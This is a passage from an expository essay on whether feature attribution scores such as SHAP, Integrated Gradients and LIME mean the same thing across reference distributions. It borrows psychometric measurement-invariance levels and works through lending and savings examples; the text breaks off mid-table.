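# Do feature attributions mean the same thing across different input distributions?

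## What a feature attribution is, and where data enter it

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a loan application, an X-ray or a sentence, into an output, such as a risk score. Large models do this in so many arithmetic steps that nobody can read the reasons for an output off the model's parameters. A common remedy is a feature attribution, which gives each feature of the input (a column of the application, a pixel, a word) a score for its share in one prediction. For images, software usually displays the scores as a heat map, called a saliency map. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how lenders, hospitals and public services use such scores to justify decisions to the people affected, guide human reviewers and show regulators that they comply with the rules.

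People also compare scores between two patients, between men and women, or between last year's customers and this year's. These comparisons make sense only if a score of 4 means the same thing on both sides. Most attribution methods compute scores relative to some set of data, so the same score may mean different things when the data differ.

A model is a function f that takes d features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns a number. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines an attribution method as any mapping that takes a model and an input and returns d numbers, φ₁ to φ_d. This broad definition does not refer to any data beyond the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines φᵢ as the contribution of feature i relative to a baseline, a second input with which the method compares x.

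Suppose a lender scores applicants with f = 2a + b, where a is years in the current job and b is years at the current address. An applicant with a = 3 and b = 4 scores 10. How much of the 10 is due to a, and how much to b?

### Five ways to compute the scores

The simplest answer is the gradient:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The gradient for feature i is the rate at which the output rises when feature i rises slightly and the other features stay fixed. For the lender's model it is (2, 1) for every applicant, and the formula uses no second input. In non-linear models, the gradient can miss a feature that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature network whose output rises with x until x = 1 and then stays constant. The output is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

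Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's own value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

For a linear model, this is the amount that feature i adds to the output relative to a value of zero, and the applicant's attributions are (6, 4). Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show how much the gradient and gradient times input can differ. Their model predicts a person's capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is almost ten times larger for the second investment. For somebody who put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, which reverses the order. Both results are valid, because the gradient measures what an additional dollar in each investment would return, while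 gradient times input measures how much of the existing capital came from each.

Counting from zero is already a comparison, though, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. They consider a linear model that includes gender as a feature, and apply it to a man. His gender gets a score of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if men are coded as 1 and the model is adjusted so that every prediction stays the same.

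Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, makes the comparison explicit by naming a baseline x′:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient for each feature along the way, and multiplies that average by the feature's change from baseline to input. For the network that goes flat at 1, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is one half and the change is 2, so the score is 1, as it should be. The lender's applicant gets scores of (6, 4) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (4, 3) from a baseline of (1, 1). The baseline can matter even more when features interact. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the product x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). The features share the credit equally, (½, ½), when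 the baseline is (0, 0), but the second feature gets all of it, (0, 1), when the baseline is (1, 0). Researchers have long disagreed about which baseline to use, especially for images, where a black one is a common choice.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which replaces the single baseline with a population. It rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The rule requires an output for every subset of features, including subsets in which most features are missing, and most models cannot run on half an input. The usual implementation fills the gaps from a reference distribution D, a set of inputs that practitioners also call background data:

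$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\; f(x_S,\, r_{\bar S})$$

Features in the set S keep their values from x, and the rest take their values from r, a random member of D. The score of feature i is then the average rise in v when feature i joins the features already present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

N is the set of all features. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of the features.

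If the reference population's averages are (1, 1), the lender's model outputs 3 on average when both features are missing, 7 when only a is present, 6 when only b is present, and 10 when both are. Adding a raises the output by 4 whether it is added first or second, and adding b raises it by 3, so the attribution is (4, 3). For a reference population with averages of (3, 1), perhaps people in steadier jobs, the four outputs are 7, 7, 10 and 10, and the attribution is (0, 3). The model and the applicant are the same, but a's attribution has fallen from 4, the larger of the two, to 0. The gradient is (2, 1) in both cases.

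For linear models, the long formula simplifies to the feature's coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average. Lundberg and Lee call this Linear SHAP. If three years in a job is two more than average in one population and exactly average in the other, its attribution is twice the coefficient in the first and zero in the second. The shortcut assumes marginal values, for which the method draws the missing features without regard to the ones present. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional values, which come only from cases that share the present features' values. With conditional values, the shortcut holds only if the features are independent, as the thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes.

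It helps to see how little of a SHAP score comes from the applicant's own prediction. With a single reference member at (1, 1), the score for a is

$$\phi_a = \tfrac12\bigl(f(3,1) - f(1,1)\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(f(3,4) - f(1,4)\bigr) = \tfrac12(7-3) + \tfrac12(10-6) = 4$$

Only f(3, 4) is the prediction that somebody wanted to explain. The other three outputs belong to inputs that the method made up with the help of the reference. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that this structure is general. For continuous models on a bounded range of inputs, take any attribution method that is linear in the model and changes little when the model's outputs change little. Each of its scores is an integral of the model's outputs against some set of weights, which may be negative. Choosing such a method therefore amounts to choosing where to run the model and how to weigh the results, and a reference distribution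 is one way of making that choice. (The gradient escapes the theorem, because a tiny ripple in f can change its slope a great deal.)

LIME is the last of the five. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many perturbed copies z of the input, run the model on each, and fit a simple model g, usually a linear one, to the results:

$$\min_{g}\; \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

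The weight π_x(z) shrinks as a copy gets further from x, and Ω is a penalty that keeps g simple. The scores are the coefficients of g, the best simple imitation of the model near x. For text and images, g works on switches that remove a word or gray out a patch, so LIME too has a stand-in for absence. Data enter LIME through the copies. A plain linear fit on a and b returns (2, 1) for the lender's model however the copies are distributed. For the network that goes flat at 1, copies that stay close to x = 2 give a slope of zero, while copies that spread below 1 give a positive slope.

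### Completeness

Integrated Gradients and SHAP share a property called completeness. The scores sum to the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline or, for SHAP, minus the average prediction over the reference distribution:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\, f(r)$$

Ancona and colleagues list "summation to delta" and "efficiency" as other names for completeness, and Lundberg and Lee call it "local accuracy". Both SHAP attributions of the applicant satisfy it. With averages of (1, 1), the mean prediction is 3, and 10 − 3 = 7 = 4 + 3. With averages of (3, 1), the mean prediction is 7, and 10 − 7 = 3 = 0 + 3. Completeness checks that a single attribution adds up to the right total. It doesn't justify comparing two attributions, because that total can change, as it does here from 7 to 3. The gradient's entries also happen to sum to 3, but they would do so for any applicant.

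### Three sets of data

An attribution such as (4, 3) depends on three sets of data. The training data determined the model f. The reference distribution determines what counts as a feature's absence, and so sets the baseline from which attributions are measured. The explained inputs are the cases whose predictions we want to explain, such as this month's applicants. These are easy to confuse because one file often serves as all three. Chen and colleagues note that practitioners usually take the reference from a moderate number of training or test cases. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, distinguish the distribution that generates a model's inputs from the reference distribution, and find that several rival Shapley methods differ only in the reference they use.

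*RelShap* (2026) treats the choice between the training data and the full dataset as the reference as negligible if the two have the same distribution, and warns against a reference that departs from the training data. That seems right for the setting it considers, which excludes large shifts. But a reference can also differ from the training data on purpose. In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) explain one 67-year-old man's predicted mortality using two references. His age and sex dominate the explanation when he is compared with the general population, but drop out when he is compared with men over 60.

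Hwang and colleagues make the same point in statistical terms. The reference is part of the quantity that SHAP estimates, so changing the reference changes the target. This effect is separate from sampling noise, which can also be large. In their experiments, with 100 reference cases per run, two runs on the same credit model and the same applicant produced top-three lists with no feature in common. Retraining the model generally changed the scores more than rerunning the explanation did on the small datasets (392 and 988 cases), but less on the large ones (about 45,000 each). They caution that some of the run-to-run variation comes from other random steps in the estimator, not from the draw of reference cases. More cases and more computation would reduce this noise, but they would not remove the gap between (4, 3) and (0, 3).

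### What can change between two attributions

Researchers classify changes in data by whether they affect p(x), how often inputs x occur, or p(y | x), how outcomes y depend on inputs. Covariate shift changes only p(x), while concept shift changes p(y | x). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with training data from one social media platform and test data from another. Its example of concept shift is classifying news as local or world news, since the correct label depends on the newspaper's location.

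The distinction is limited because, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows, the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones. For example, a lender who has only seen applicants with less than five years in a job has no record of how those with twenty years used to repay, and so cannot tell whether their repayment has changed. To address this, Chen and Xia pair old inputs with nearby new ones and compare outcomes across the pairs.

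None of the five formulas above contains y, so concept shift doesn't change a model's attributions until someone retrains it. Even if applicants with long tenure begin to default in large numbers, the attributions for f = 2a + b will still credit them for each year of tenure. Covariate shift affects attributions without retraining because it changes the inputs being explained. It also changes the reference if the analyst draws a new one from the new data.

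So two attributions can differ because of the reference, the correlations between features, the explained inputs or the model. The lender's example covers three of these, with SHAP scores throughout:

| What changes | Setting | Scores for (a, b) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | f = 2a + b, input (3, 4), reference averages (1, 1) | (4, 3) | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| The reference | averages become (3, 1) | (0, 3) | 10 − 7 = 3 |
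| The explained input | input becomes (5, 4) | (8, 3) | 14 − 3 = 11 |
| The model | retraining gives f = a + 2b | (2, 6) | 11 − 3 = 8 |

Correlations between features affect marginal values only when the model has an interaction, because the marginal values of a linear model depend only on the feature averages. An example is the model ab at the input (1, 1), with a reference in which each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each feature gets a score of 0.375 if the two are independent and 0.25 if they always take the same value, even though the averages are the same in both cases.

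In practice several of these change at once, and which changes are visible depends on the analyst's settings. Suppose the average applicant moves from (1, 1) to (3, 1). If the lender keeps the old reference, the new applicants' average score for a is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. If the lender's software draws a new reference from the new applicants, the average is 2 × (3 − 3) = 0, the same as before the shift. A chart of average scores over time would jump with the old reference and stay flat with the new one.

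The applicant at (5, 4) scores higher on a than the applicant at (3, 4) because they have spent longer in the job. It is much less clear that the same applicant's scores of 4 and 0 are on one scale. Which of these changes alter what the score means, and which alter only its value?

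## How psychologists test whether a score means the same in two groups

Psychologists have long had this problem with questionnaires, and their tests for it can serve as a template for attributions. If two groups answer the same questions and one scores higher, its members may have more of the trait, or the questions may work differently for them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Testing for Measurement Invariance* uses the example of shame and guilt, two items in a widely used inventory of moods. People in individualistic cultures generally consider both emotions negative, while people in collectivistic cultures see them somewhat positively, as part of self-reflection and self-improvement. High scores on these items are therefore weaker evidence of a bad mood in collectivistic cultures. An international version of the inventory drops items whose meaning varies between cultures,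 but many researchers still use the original.

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if the answers depend on the trait and not on the group. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, write the condition as

$$P(Y \mid \eta, G) = P(Y \mid \eta)$$

where Y is the answer, η (eta) the trait and G the group. For example, a man and a woman with the same beliefs about crying should be equally likely to tick each box on a questionnaire about crying. The groups themselves may still differ in the trait. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, stress that invariance makes scores comparable, which is different from making them equal. The preprint *Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats invariance as a causal concept. In causal terms, being in a group may change a person's trait, and through it the answers, but it may not change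 the answers by any other route.

### The factor model

Nobody can observe η directly. Factor analysis infers it from several items, on the assumption that the trait causes the answers:

$$y_p = \nu_p + \lambda_p\,\eta + \varepsilon_p$$

The score on item p is an intercept ν, plus a loading λ times the trait, plus noise ε. The intercept is the expected score of someone whose trait level is zero, and the loading is how many points the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit. In an example from Leitgöb and colleagues, the trait is attitude toward immigration, measured by three items on whether immigrants should be welcome, supported on arrival and encouraged to come.

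In each group, the average score on an item is ν + λα, where α is the group's average trait level. If group A averages 3 on an item and group B averages 3.5, the difference may come from any of the three quantities, and we can't tell which from a single item. More items help because a difference in the trait should affect all of them, in proportion to their loadings. Suppose three items have loadings of 1, and group A averages (3, 3, 3). If group B averages (3.5, 3, 3), the simplest explanation is that the first item has a higher intercept in B. A higher trait level in B would be the simplest explanation if B averaged (3.5, 3.5, 3.5).

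The second inference can fail if people in group B tend to tick higher boxes whatever the question. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) point out in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite* that invariance tests can detect only effects specific to certain items, so they typically miss a response style that affects all of them.

### Four levels of invariance

Psychologists distinguish four levels of invariance, each adding a requirement to the one before. Configural invariance requires that the same items reflect the same trait in both groups, but the loadings and intercepts may differ. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, this is not enough to permit any comparison between the groups. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, which lets researchers compare how the trait varies with something else, such as age. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, which lets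 them compare the groups' average trait levels. Strict invariance also requires the noise to have the same variance in both groups.

Suppose an item has a loading of 1 in both groups, but an intercept of 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B. A person with a trait level of 2 has an expected score of 3 in group A and 3.5 in group B. Anybody who compares these scores directly will wrongly conclude that the person in group B has more of the trait. Differences within each group are still comparable, because in both groups someone at trait level 4 has an expected score 2 points higher than someone at level 2. If researchers knew the intercepts, they could fix the problem by subtracting 0.5 from every score in group B.

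Now let both intercepts be 1, but let the loading in group B be 1.5. The expected scores in A and B are 3 and 4 at trait level 2, and 5 and 7 at level 4. The same two-unit increase in the trait raises the expected score by 2 points in A and 3 in B. If the trait rises by 0.1 a year with age in both groups, the item score rises by 0.1 a year in A and 0.15 in B, so age appears to matter more in B. Subtracting a constant can't fix this, because the gap between the groups grows with the trait.

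| Expected score in group B (in group A it is always 1 + trait) | A and B at trait level 2 | A and B at trait level 4 | Highest level this item meets, noise aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + trait | 3 and 3 | 5 and 5 | Scalar |
| 1.5 + trait | 3 and 3.5 | 5 and 5.5 | Metric |
| 1 + 1.5 × trait | 3 and 4 | 5 and 7 | Configural |
| 1.5 × trait | 3 and 3 | 5 and 6 | Configural |

In the last row, the two people at trait level 2 get the same score even though both the intercept and the loading differ, so a match at one trait level is weak evidence that scores match at other levels.

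Robitzsch and Lüdtke dispute Leitgöb and colleagues' account of what metric invariance permits. Suppose older people in one country read "encouraged to come" differently from younger people with the same attitude. Age then directly affects responses to that item, which distorts the estimated link between age and attitude. A test of the three attitude items alone cannot detect this, because age is not in the model. Researchers comparing the effect of age would have to add age to the model and check that it affects the items only through the attitude.

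Most applied studies don't test for strict invariance, on the grounds that noise averages out and doesn't move a group's mean. That is true for items that can take any value, but Tse and colleagues show that it fails for yes/no questions and rating scales, where a person's inner response has to cross a threshold before the answer changes. Suppose people say yes when trait plus noise exceeds 1. Among people with a trait level of 0, about 16% will say yes if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and about 31% if it has a standard deviation of 2, so the noisier group will seem to have more of the trait.

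Tse and colleagues simulated answers from 1,000 men and women to seven items on whether crying helps. The true difference between the sexes was 0.2. The loadings and thresholds were the same for both sexes, but the noise differed on three items. A t test on the average scores did not detect the difference, either for yes/no items (p = 0.16) or for five-point items (p = 0.22). A model that let the noise differ on those three items and held it equal on the other four detected the difference in both cases. Unequal noise can also produce false positives, at rates up to about 20% in their larger simulation.

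### How the tests work

The standard method, which Karl Jöreskog introduced in 1971, is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The analyst fits the factor model to all groups at once, first with separate loadings and intercepts for each group, then with equal loadings, then with equal intercepts as well. Each added constraint usually makes the model fit the data worse, so the analyst has to decide how much worse is acceptable.

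Cheung (2025), in *Measurement Invariance*, gives two common criteria. One is the likelihood-ratio test:

$$\Delta\chi^2 = \chi^2_{\text{constrained}} - \chi^2_{\text{unconstrained}}$$

The χ² (chi-square) of a model measures how far its predictions are from the data. If the constraints are true, adding them should increase χ² by no more than chance would produce, given the number of constraints. The other criterion uses the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. Analysts reject the constraints if adding them lowers the CFI by more than 0.01.

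The likelihood-ratio test and the fit indices can disagree. *The relevance of basic psychological needs and subject interest as explanatory variables* compares students in Germany who dropped out with students who did not (2,662 in total). Requiring equal intercepts added 12 constraints and raised χ² from 1005.17 to 1048.91. This increase of 43.74 is about twice the threshold of 21.03 above which a plain likelihood-ratio test rejects the constraints at the 5% level. However, the CFI fell only from 0.954 to 0.953. The researchers relied on fit indices and concluded that invariance held.

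Their choice is the usual one, because χ² grows with the sample. A discrepancy too small to matter will pass the test in a sample of 200 and fail it in a sample of 20,000. But *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe*, a study of a depression questionnaire, notes that only a few simulation studies have produced cut-offs for the CFI, and that none of them looked at more than two groups. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* reports a rival cut-off of 0.002, which is five times as strict, but even this may detect only large violations in a sample of 400. *A comprehensive re-evaluation of the psychometric properties of the Kaufman survey*, a study of a test for young children, is more lenient and accepts declines of up to 0.02.

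One proposed remedy is to simulate cut-offs for the particular model and sample, since fit indices depend on both. *Validation of the Parent-report Pandemic Anxiety Scale (PAS-P)* did this for the overall fit of its models but used the fixed cut-off of 0.01 to compare levels.

Hayduk (2016) argues in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* that researchers often accept the configural model, where the whole sequence starts, without testing it properly. If that model is wrong, a small loss of fit at the next step shows only that the restricted model is about as wrong as the first.

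### When only some items pass

Full scalar invariance is rare in survey data. When a test fails, researchers usually look for the items responsible, using an index that estimates how much dropping a given constraint would improve the fit. They then let those items' loadings or intercepts differ between groups and keep the rest equal. This is called partial invariance, and the usual rule is that two items with equal loadings and intercepts are enough to compare averages.

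Researchers disagree about how many intercepts can differ between groups before scores stop being comparable. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* compared people who took an online test under supervision with two unsupervised groups. For short-term memory, holding the intercepts equal lowered the CFI by 0.043, and the model fitted acceptably only after the researchers freed 6 of 27 intercepts (22%), slightly above their limit of 20%. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* kept only two intercepts equal for its autonomy items, and cites a simulation in which comparisons could be unbiased even when up to 80% of the items were non-invariant. Leitgöb and colleagues report that a few earlier studies found partial invariance insufficient, while the same simulation, which is more recent and detailed, found it sufficient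 under various conditions.

Bayesian approximate invariance is one of the methods that do not sort items into good and bad. It lets every loading and intercept differ a little between groups but pulls the differences toward zero. It works well when many small differences cancel out. When a difference is large or systematic, the pull distorts the estimates, including those for the good items.

### What researchers do in practice

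Putnick and Bornstein (2016) reviewed 126 articles containing 269 invariance tests and had the impression that testing was quickly becoming standard. But a sample of tests cannot show how often researchers make comparisons without testing invariance. *The dire disregard of measurement invariance testing* examined 426 psychology articles with open data, 96 of which contained a total of 929 comparisons. Researchers had tested invariance for only 4% of the comparisons, and none of the reported tests could be reproduced from the data. The paper also reports 174 new tests, run where the samples were large enough. Scalar invariance held in 26% of them, and invariance failed completely in 58%.

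If those figures are typical, most published comparisons of group averages lack the support textbooks require. Either many of the comparisons are unsound or the requirement is too strict.

### Is invariance necessary?

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, take the second view. They argue that when invariance tests fail in studies of values across countries, as they often do, a main cause is that a country's average limits how much its answers can vary. Methodologists usually conclude instead that people in different countries understand the items differently. On a scale from 1 to 10, the variance can be as high as 20.25 if a country's average is 5.5, but only 4.25 if its average is 9.5, because most people must then be near the top. With less variation, the items correlate less and their loadings change, even if everybody understands the questions in the same way.

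They add that the failures do little harm, because their index of emancipative values predicts what it should across countries despite failing the tests. Welzel had already made a similar case in a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*. He contrasted "internal coherence", meaning how well the items fit together, with "external linkages" to other things the trait should be related to, and complained that scholars throw out useful measures for lack of the first.

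Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, answer on three points. On the arithmetic, they note that factor models for ordered categories already exist, and that these can allow for crowding at the end of a scale because they place thresholds between the trait and the box a person ticks. This seems right, but it also concedes Welzel and colleagues' point that a failed linear test doesn't prove a difference in understanding. Suppose the expected answer rises with the trait and then levels off near the top, along the same curve in both countries. The item is then invariant by the formal definition. But if people in one country are mostly on the steep part of the curve and people in the other are mostly on the flat part, a linear factor model will find a larger loading in the first country. An invariance test that allows for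 the curve wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way.

The second disagreement is over whether the factor model applies at all. Welzel and colleagues regard their index as formative, meaning that the items define the trait instead of reflecting it, much as income and education together define social status. Items in a formative index need not correlate, so a failed factor model does not count against it. Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel's side gives too little theoretical reason for treating the index as formative and ignores that a formative index is harder to validate.

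Their third point, the strongest, is that checking a measure against related variables already assumes that its scores are comparable. If translation adds half a point to the score of every rich country, the index will correlate better with wealth, and researchers who expected that correlation will take it as evidence that the index works. External linkages are good evidence only if the bias in the items is unrelated to the outside variable, which is hard to establish for countries because they differ in many ways at once. Welzel's side maintains in its rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), that non-invariance is an artifact of differing group averages and therefore inconclusive.

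*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) largely agrees with Welzel, pointing out that psychometricians developed invariance tests to make the selection of individuals fair, for example in school admissions and hiring. In that setting, any effect of group membership on an item is a nuisance, but researchers who compare societies may want to study those effects. The paper's example, a scale of how fair people consider their society, failed scalar invariance across 30 countries.

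Robitzsch and Lüdtke go further and deny that comparing groups requires any form of invariance. They show that full invariance means that the difference between groups is the same on every item, after adjusting for the loadings. But researchers often report averages of effects that vary, such as the average effect of a drug that helps some patients more than others. They can likewise average the difference between groups over items on which it varies. Invariance would guarantee the same result from any subset of the items, but a researcher whose questionnaire is fixed has no use for that guarantee. An item may also work differently in two groups because of the trait itself, in which case removing it makes the measure worse.

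They also argue that the standard fixes require a choice that the data can't determine. In the earlier three-item example, group A averages (3, 3, 3) and group B averages (3.5, 3, 3). Treating the first item as the exception, as partial invariance does, gives no difference in the trait. A model that forces all intercepts to be equal and weighs the items equally gives a difference of 0.17, the average of 0.5, 0 and 0. Trusting only the first item gives 0.5. With more than two groups, partial invariance can also mean comparing Poland with Germany on different items from those used to compare Poland with Austria. Robitzsch and Lüdtke would rather keep all the items and accept that the model is not exactly true.

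Robitzsch and Lüdtke's argument works for a claim about these particular items. "Group B scores 0.17 higher on average on these three questions" is true whatever the intercepts are. To claim that group B has more of the trait, researchers still need a reason to think that the items measure the trait in both groups. Robitzsch and Lüdtke agree that researchers must provide one, for example by checking translations, but deny that a statistical test can provide it.

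Raykov (2024) replies in *Measurement Invariance is Not Sufficient for Meaningful and Valid Group Comparisons* that, within the factor model, invariance does not in general guarantee that the groups' constructs are comparable. The tests compare loadings and intercepts, and two different traits could in principle produce the same values. Establishing that the items have the same content may require linguists, ethnologists or other experts. This is compatible with Robitzsch and Lüdtke's view that invariance is unnecessary, since a condition can be both unnecessary and insufficient.

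Experiments can measure how often the tests are fooled in this way. In the first of five experiments in *Measurement Invariance Testing Works*, some participants answered questions about the meaning of life and others answered questions about the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense word. A good test should find that the two versions measure different things, and the paper concludes that the tests work. However, subtle differences in meaning between two countries would be harder to detect than this extreme one.

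### Comparing two people

Even *The Mismeasure of Culture* defends invariance testing when scores are used to select individuals. But *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) shows that scalar invariance is not enough for comparing individuals from different groups. It ensures that people with the same trait level have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. An employer comparing two applicants must infer their trait levels from their scores, and so needs people with the same score to have the same expected trait level.

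The two conditions differ because scores contain noise. A very high score is probably due in part to luck, so the best estimate of the person's trait lies somewhere between the score and the average of the person's group. The less reliable the test, the closer the estimate is to the group average. Under scalar invariance, the expected trait level of someone in group G with a total score S is

$$E(\eta \mid S, G) = \alpha_G\,(1 - \omega_G) + \omega_G\,C, \qquad C = \frac{S - \sum_p \nu_p}{\sum_p \lambda_p}$$

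α is again the group's average trait level, and C is the total score converted into units of the trait. The reliability ω (omega) is the share of the variance in total scores that the trait explains. Suppose ω is 0.8 in both groups and the average trait levels are 0 and 0.5. If one person from each group has a score that converts to C = 1, their expected trait levels are 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.9. The same score therefore corresponds to different expected trait levels, even though the questionnaire works identically in both groups.

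For the same score to have the same implication in every group, the groups must also have equal reliabilities and equal average trait levels. Strict invariance is not enough either, because the averages can still differ, and better-worded items cannot make two populations equal on average.

Sočan measures the effect with data from a ten-item resilience scale, scored from 0 to 40, that passed the test of scalar invariance between people with more and less education. The more educated group was 0.342 standard deviations more resilient on average, and the scale was less reliable for them (0.788 against 0.840). People with the same score had the same expected resilience in both groups only at 32.8 points. At lower scores, the more educated person had higher expected resilience than a less educated person with the same score, and at higher scores they had lower expected resilience. Sočan tentatively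 treats differences of up to 0.2 standard deviations as negligible, and the difference exceeded that only at scores of 12 or less.

The error is often small in other cases too. It never exceeds 0.15 standard deviations when the two groups have equal reliabilities of at least 0.7 and their averages are no more than half a standard deviation apart. It grows when the reliabilities differ, especially at extreme scores, and would disappear if the test were perfectly reliable. Sočan therefore recommends checking for scalar invariance, then equal reliabilities, then equal averages, and plotting the error at each score before using the test to compare individuals.

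## What invariance would mean for an attribution

Carrying the levels of invariance over to attributions requires a stand-in for the questionnaire item and one for the trait. Let a feature's attribution take the place of the item score, and the feature's value the place of the trait. For a linear model with weights w and reference averages m, the Linear SHAP formula of Lundberg and Lee then has the form of the factor model:

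$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - m_i) = -w_i m_i + w_i\,x_i$$

The weight corresponds to the loading, because the score rises by w points when the feature rises by one unit. The intercept is −wm, the score of an input whose feature value is zero. No published study appears to have run a multi-group invariance test on feature attributions, so this mapping is an analogy developed here, not an established method.

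The two groups can be two references, two populations of explained inputs or two versions of the model. Configural invariance means that the same features have non-zero scores in both groups. Metric invariance means that a given change in a feature changes its score by the same amount in both groups, and scalar invariance also requires the zero point to be the same.

### A new reference average

For the lender's model f = 2a + b, the score for years in the job is 2a − 2 if the reference population averages one year and 2a − 6 if it averages three. The loading is 2 in both cases, but the intercept drops by 4. So changing the reference preserves metric invariance but breaks scalar invariance.

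Applicants with three and five years in the job score 4 and 8 with the first reference, and 0 and 4 with the second. Their order and the 4-point gap between them stay the same. But the sign of a score can change. An applicant with two years goes from 2 to −2, so the same tenure counts in their favor with the first reference and against them with the second. The order of the features within one applicant can change too, as (4, 3) and (0, 3) showed. An analyst who knows both averages can convert tenure scores from the second reference to the first by adding 4 points to each.

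Rankings of features over a whole population can also change with the reference averages, because analysts often rank features by their average absolute scores. Suppose three applicants have 1, 3 and 5 years in the job and 1, 4 and 7 years at their address. With reference averages of (1, 1), the average absolute scores are 4 for the job and 3 for the address. With averages of (3, 1), they are 2.7 and 3, so the address ranks first. The standard deviation of the scores doesn't depend on the reference averages, and it ranks the job first in both cases (3.3 against 2.4).

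Rescaling the scores does not solve this. *Outraged AI* (2025), a study of how language models enforce fairness, trained a separate classifier for each of its groups and explained each with SHAP. To make the groups comparable, the researchers divided every score by the sum of the absolute scores for the same decision. This would remove a difference that multiplies all scores by the same factor, such as one classifier having an output scale twice as long, but a score of zero would stay zero. For the lender's applicant, (4, 3) and (0, 3) would become (0.57, 0.43) and (0, 1), which still disagree.

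The loading stays the same under a new reference because, in a linear model with independent features, adding a feature changes the expected output by the same amount whichever features are already present, as *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves. With marginal values, this also holds for any model that is a sum of curves, one for each feature. The score is then the value of the feature's curve at x minus the curve's average over the reference population, so a new reference shifts the curve up or down without changing its shape.

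A curved relationship can still mislead an analyst who compares two populations of explained inputs, just as it can mislead researchers who compare countries near the top of a scale. For the network whose output goes flat at x = 1, a straight line fitted to the scores has a slope of 1 in a population below 1 and 0 in a population above it.

### When features interact

Now let f = x₁ × x₂, for example total savings as the number of months times the monthly amount in hundreds of dollars. Assume marginal values and a reference population in which the two features are independent. The expected output is m₁m₂ when both features are missing, x₁m₂ when only the first is present, m₁x₂ when only the second is present, and x₁x₂ when both are. The score for x₁ averages its effect over the two orders in which the features can join:

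$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(x_1m_2 - m_1m_2) + \tfrac12(x_1x_2 - m_1x_2) = \tfrac12\,(x_1 - m_1)(m_2 + x_2)$$

The slope in x₁ is ½(m₂ + x₂). An extra month adds m₂ to the model's output when the person's monthly amount is missing and x₂ when it is present, and SHAP averages the two. For somebody who saves 200 dollars a month (x₂ = 2), the slope is 1 if the reference population saves nothing on average and 2 if it saves 200 on average. So changing the other feature's reference average breaks metric invariance, even if the model, the inputs and the reference average of x₁ stay the same.

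Suppose m₁ = 1, and compare two people who have saved 200 dollars a month, one for three months and the other for five. Their scores for months are 2 and 4 when m₂ = 0, and 4 and 8 when m₂ = 2. The gap between them doubles, so adding a constant can't make the two sets of scores match. The two references agree only on somebody who has saved for one month, whose score is 0 under both. If the reference population withdraws 200 dollars a month on average (m₂ = −2), the slope is zero and the score for months is 0 for anybody who saves 200 dollars a month, so even configural invariance can fail.

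Comparisons between people with different monthly amounts are even less reliable. One person has saved 200 dollars a month for three months, and another has saved 500 dollars a month for two. Their scores for months are 2 and 2.5 when m₂ = 0, but 4 and 3.5 when m₂ = 2, so their order reverses.

| Statement | Linear model: score of a feature whose own reference average changes | Product: score of x₁ when only m₂ changes |
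|---|---|---|
| Sign of the score | Can flip (2 becomes −2) | Survives while m₂ + x₂ keeps its sign |
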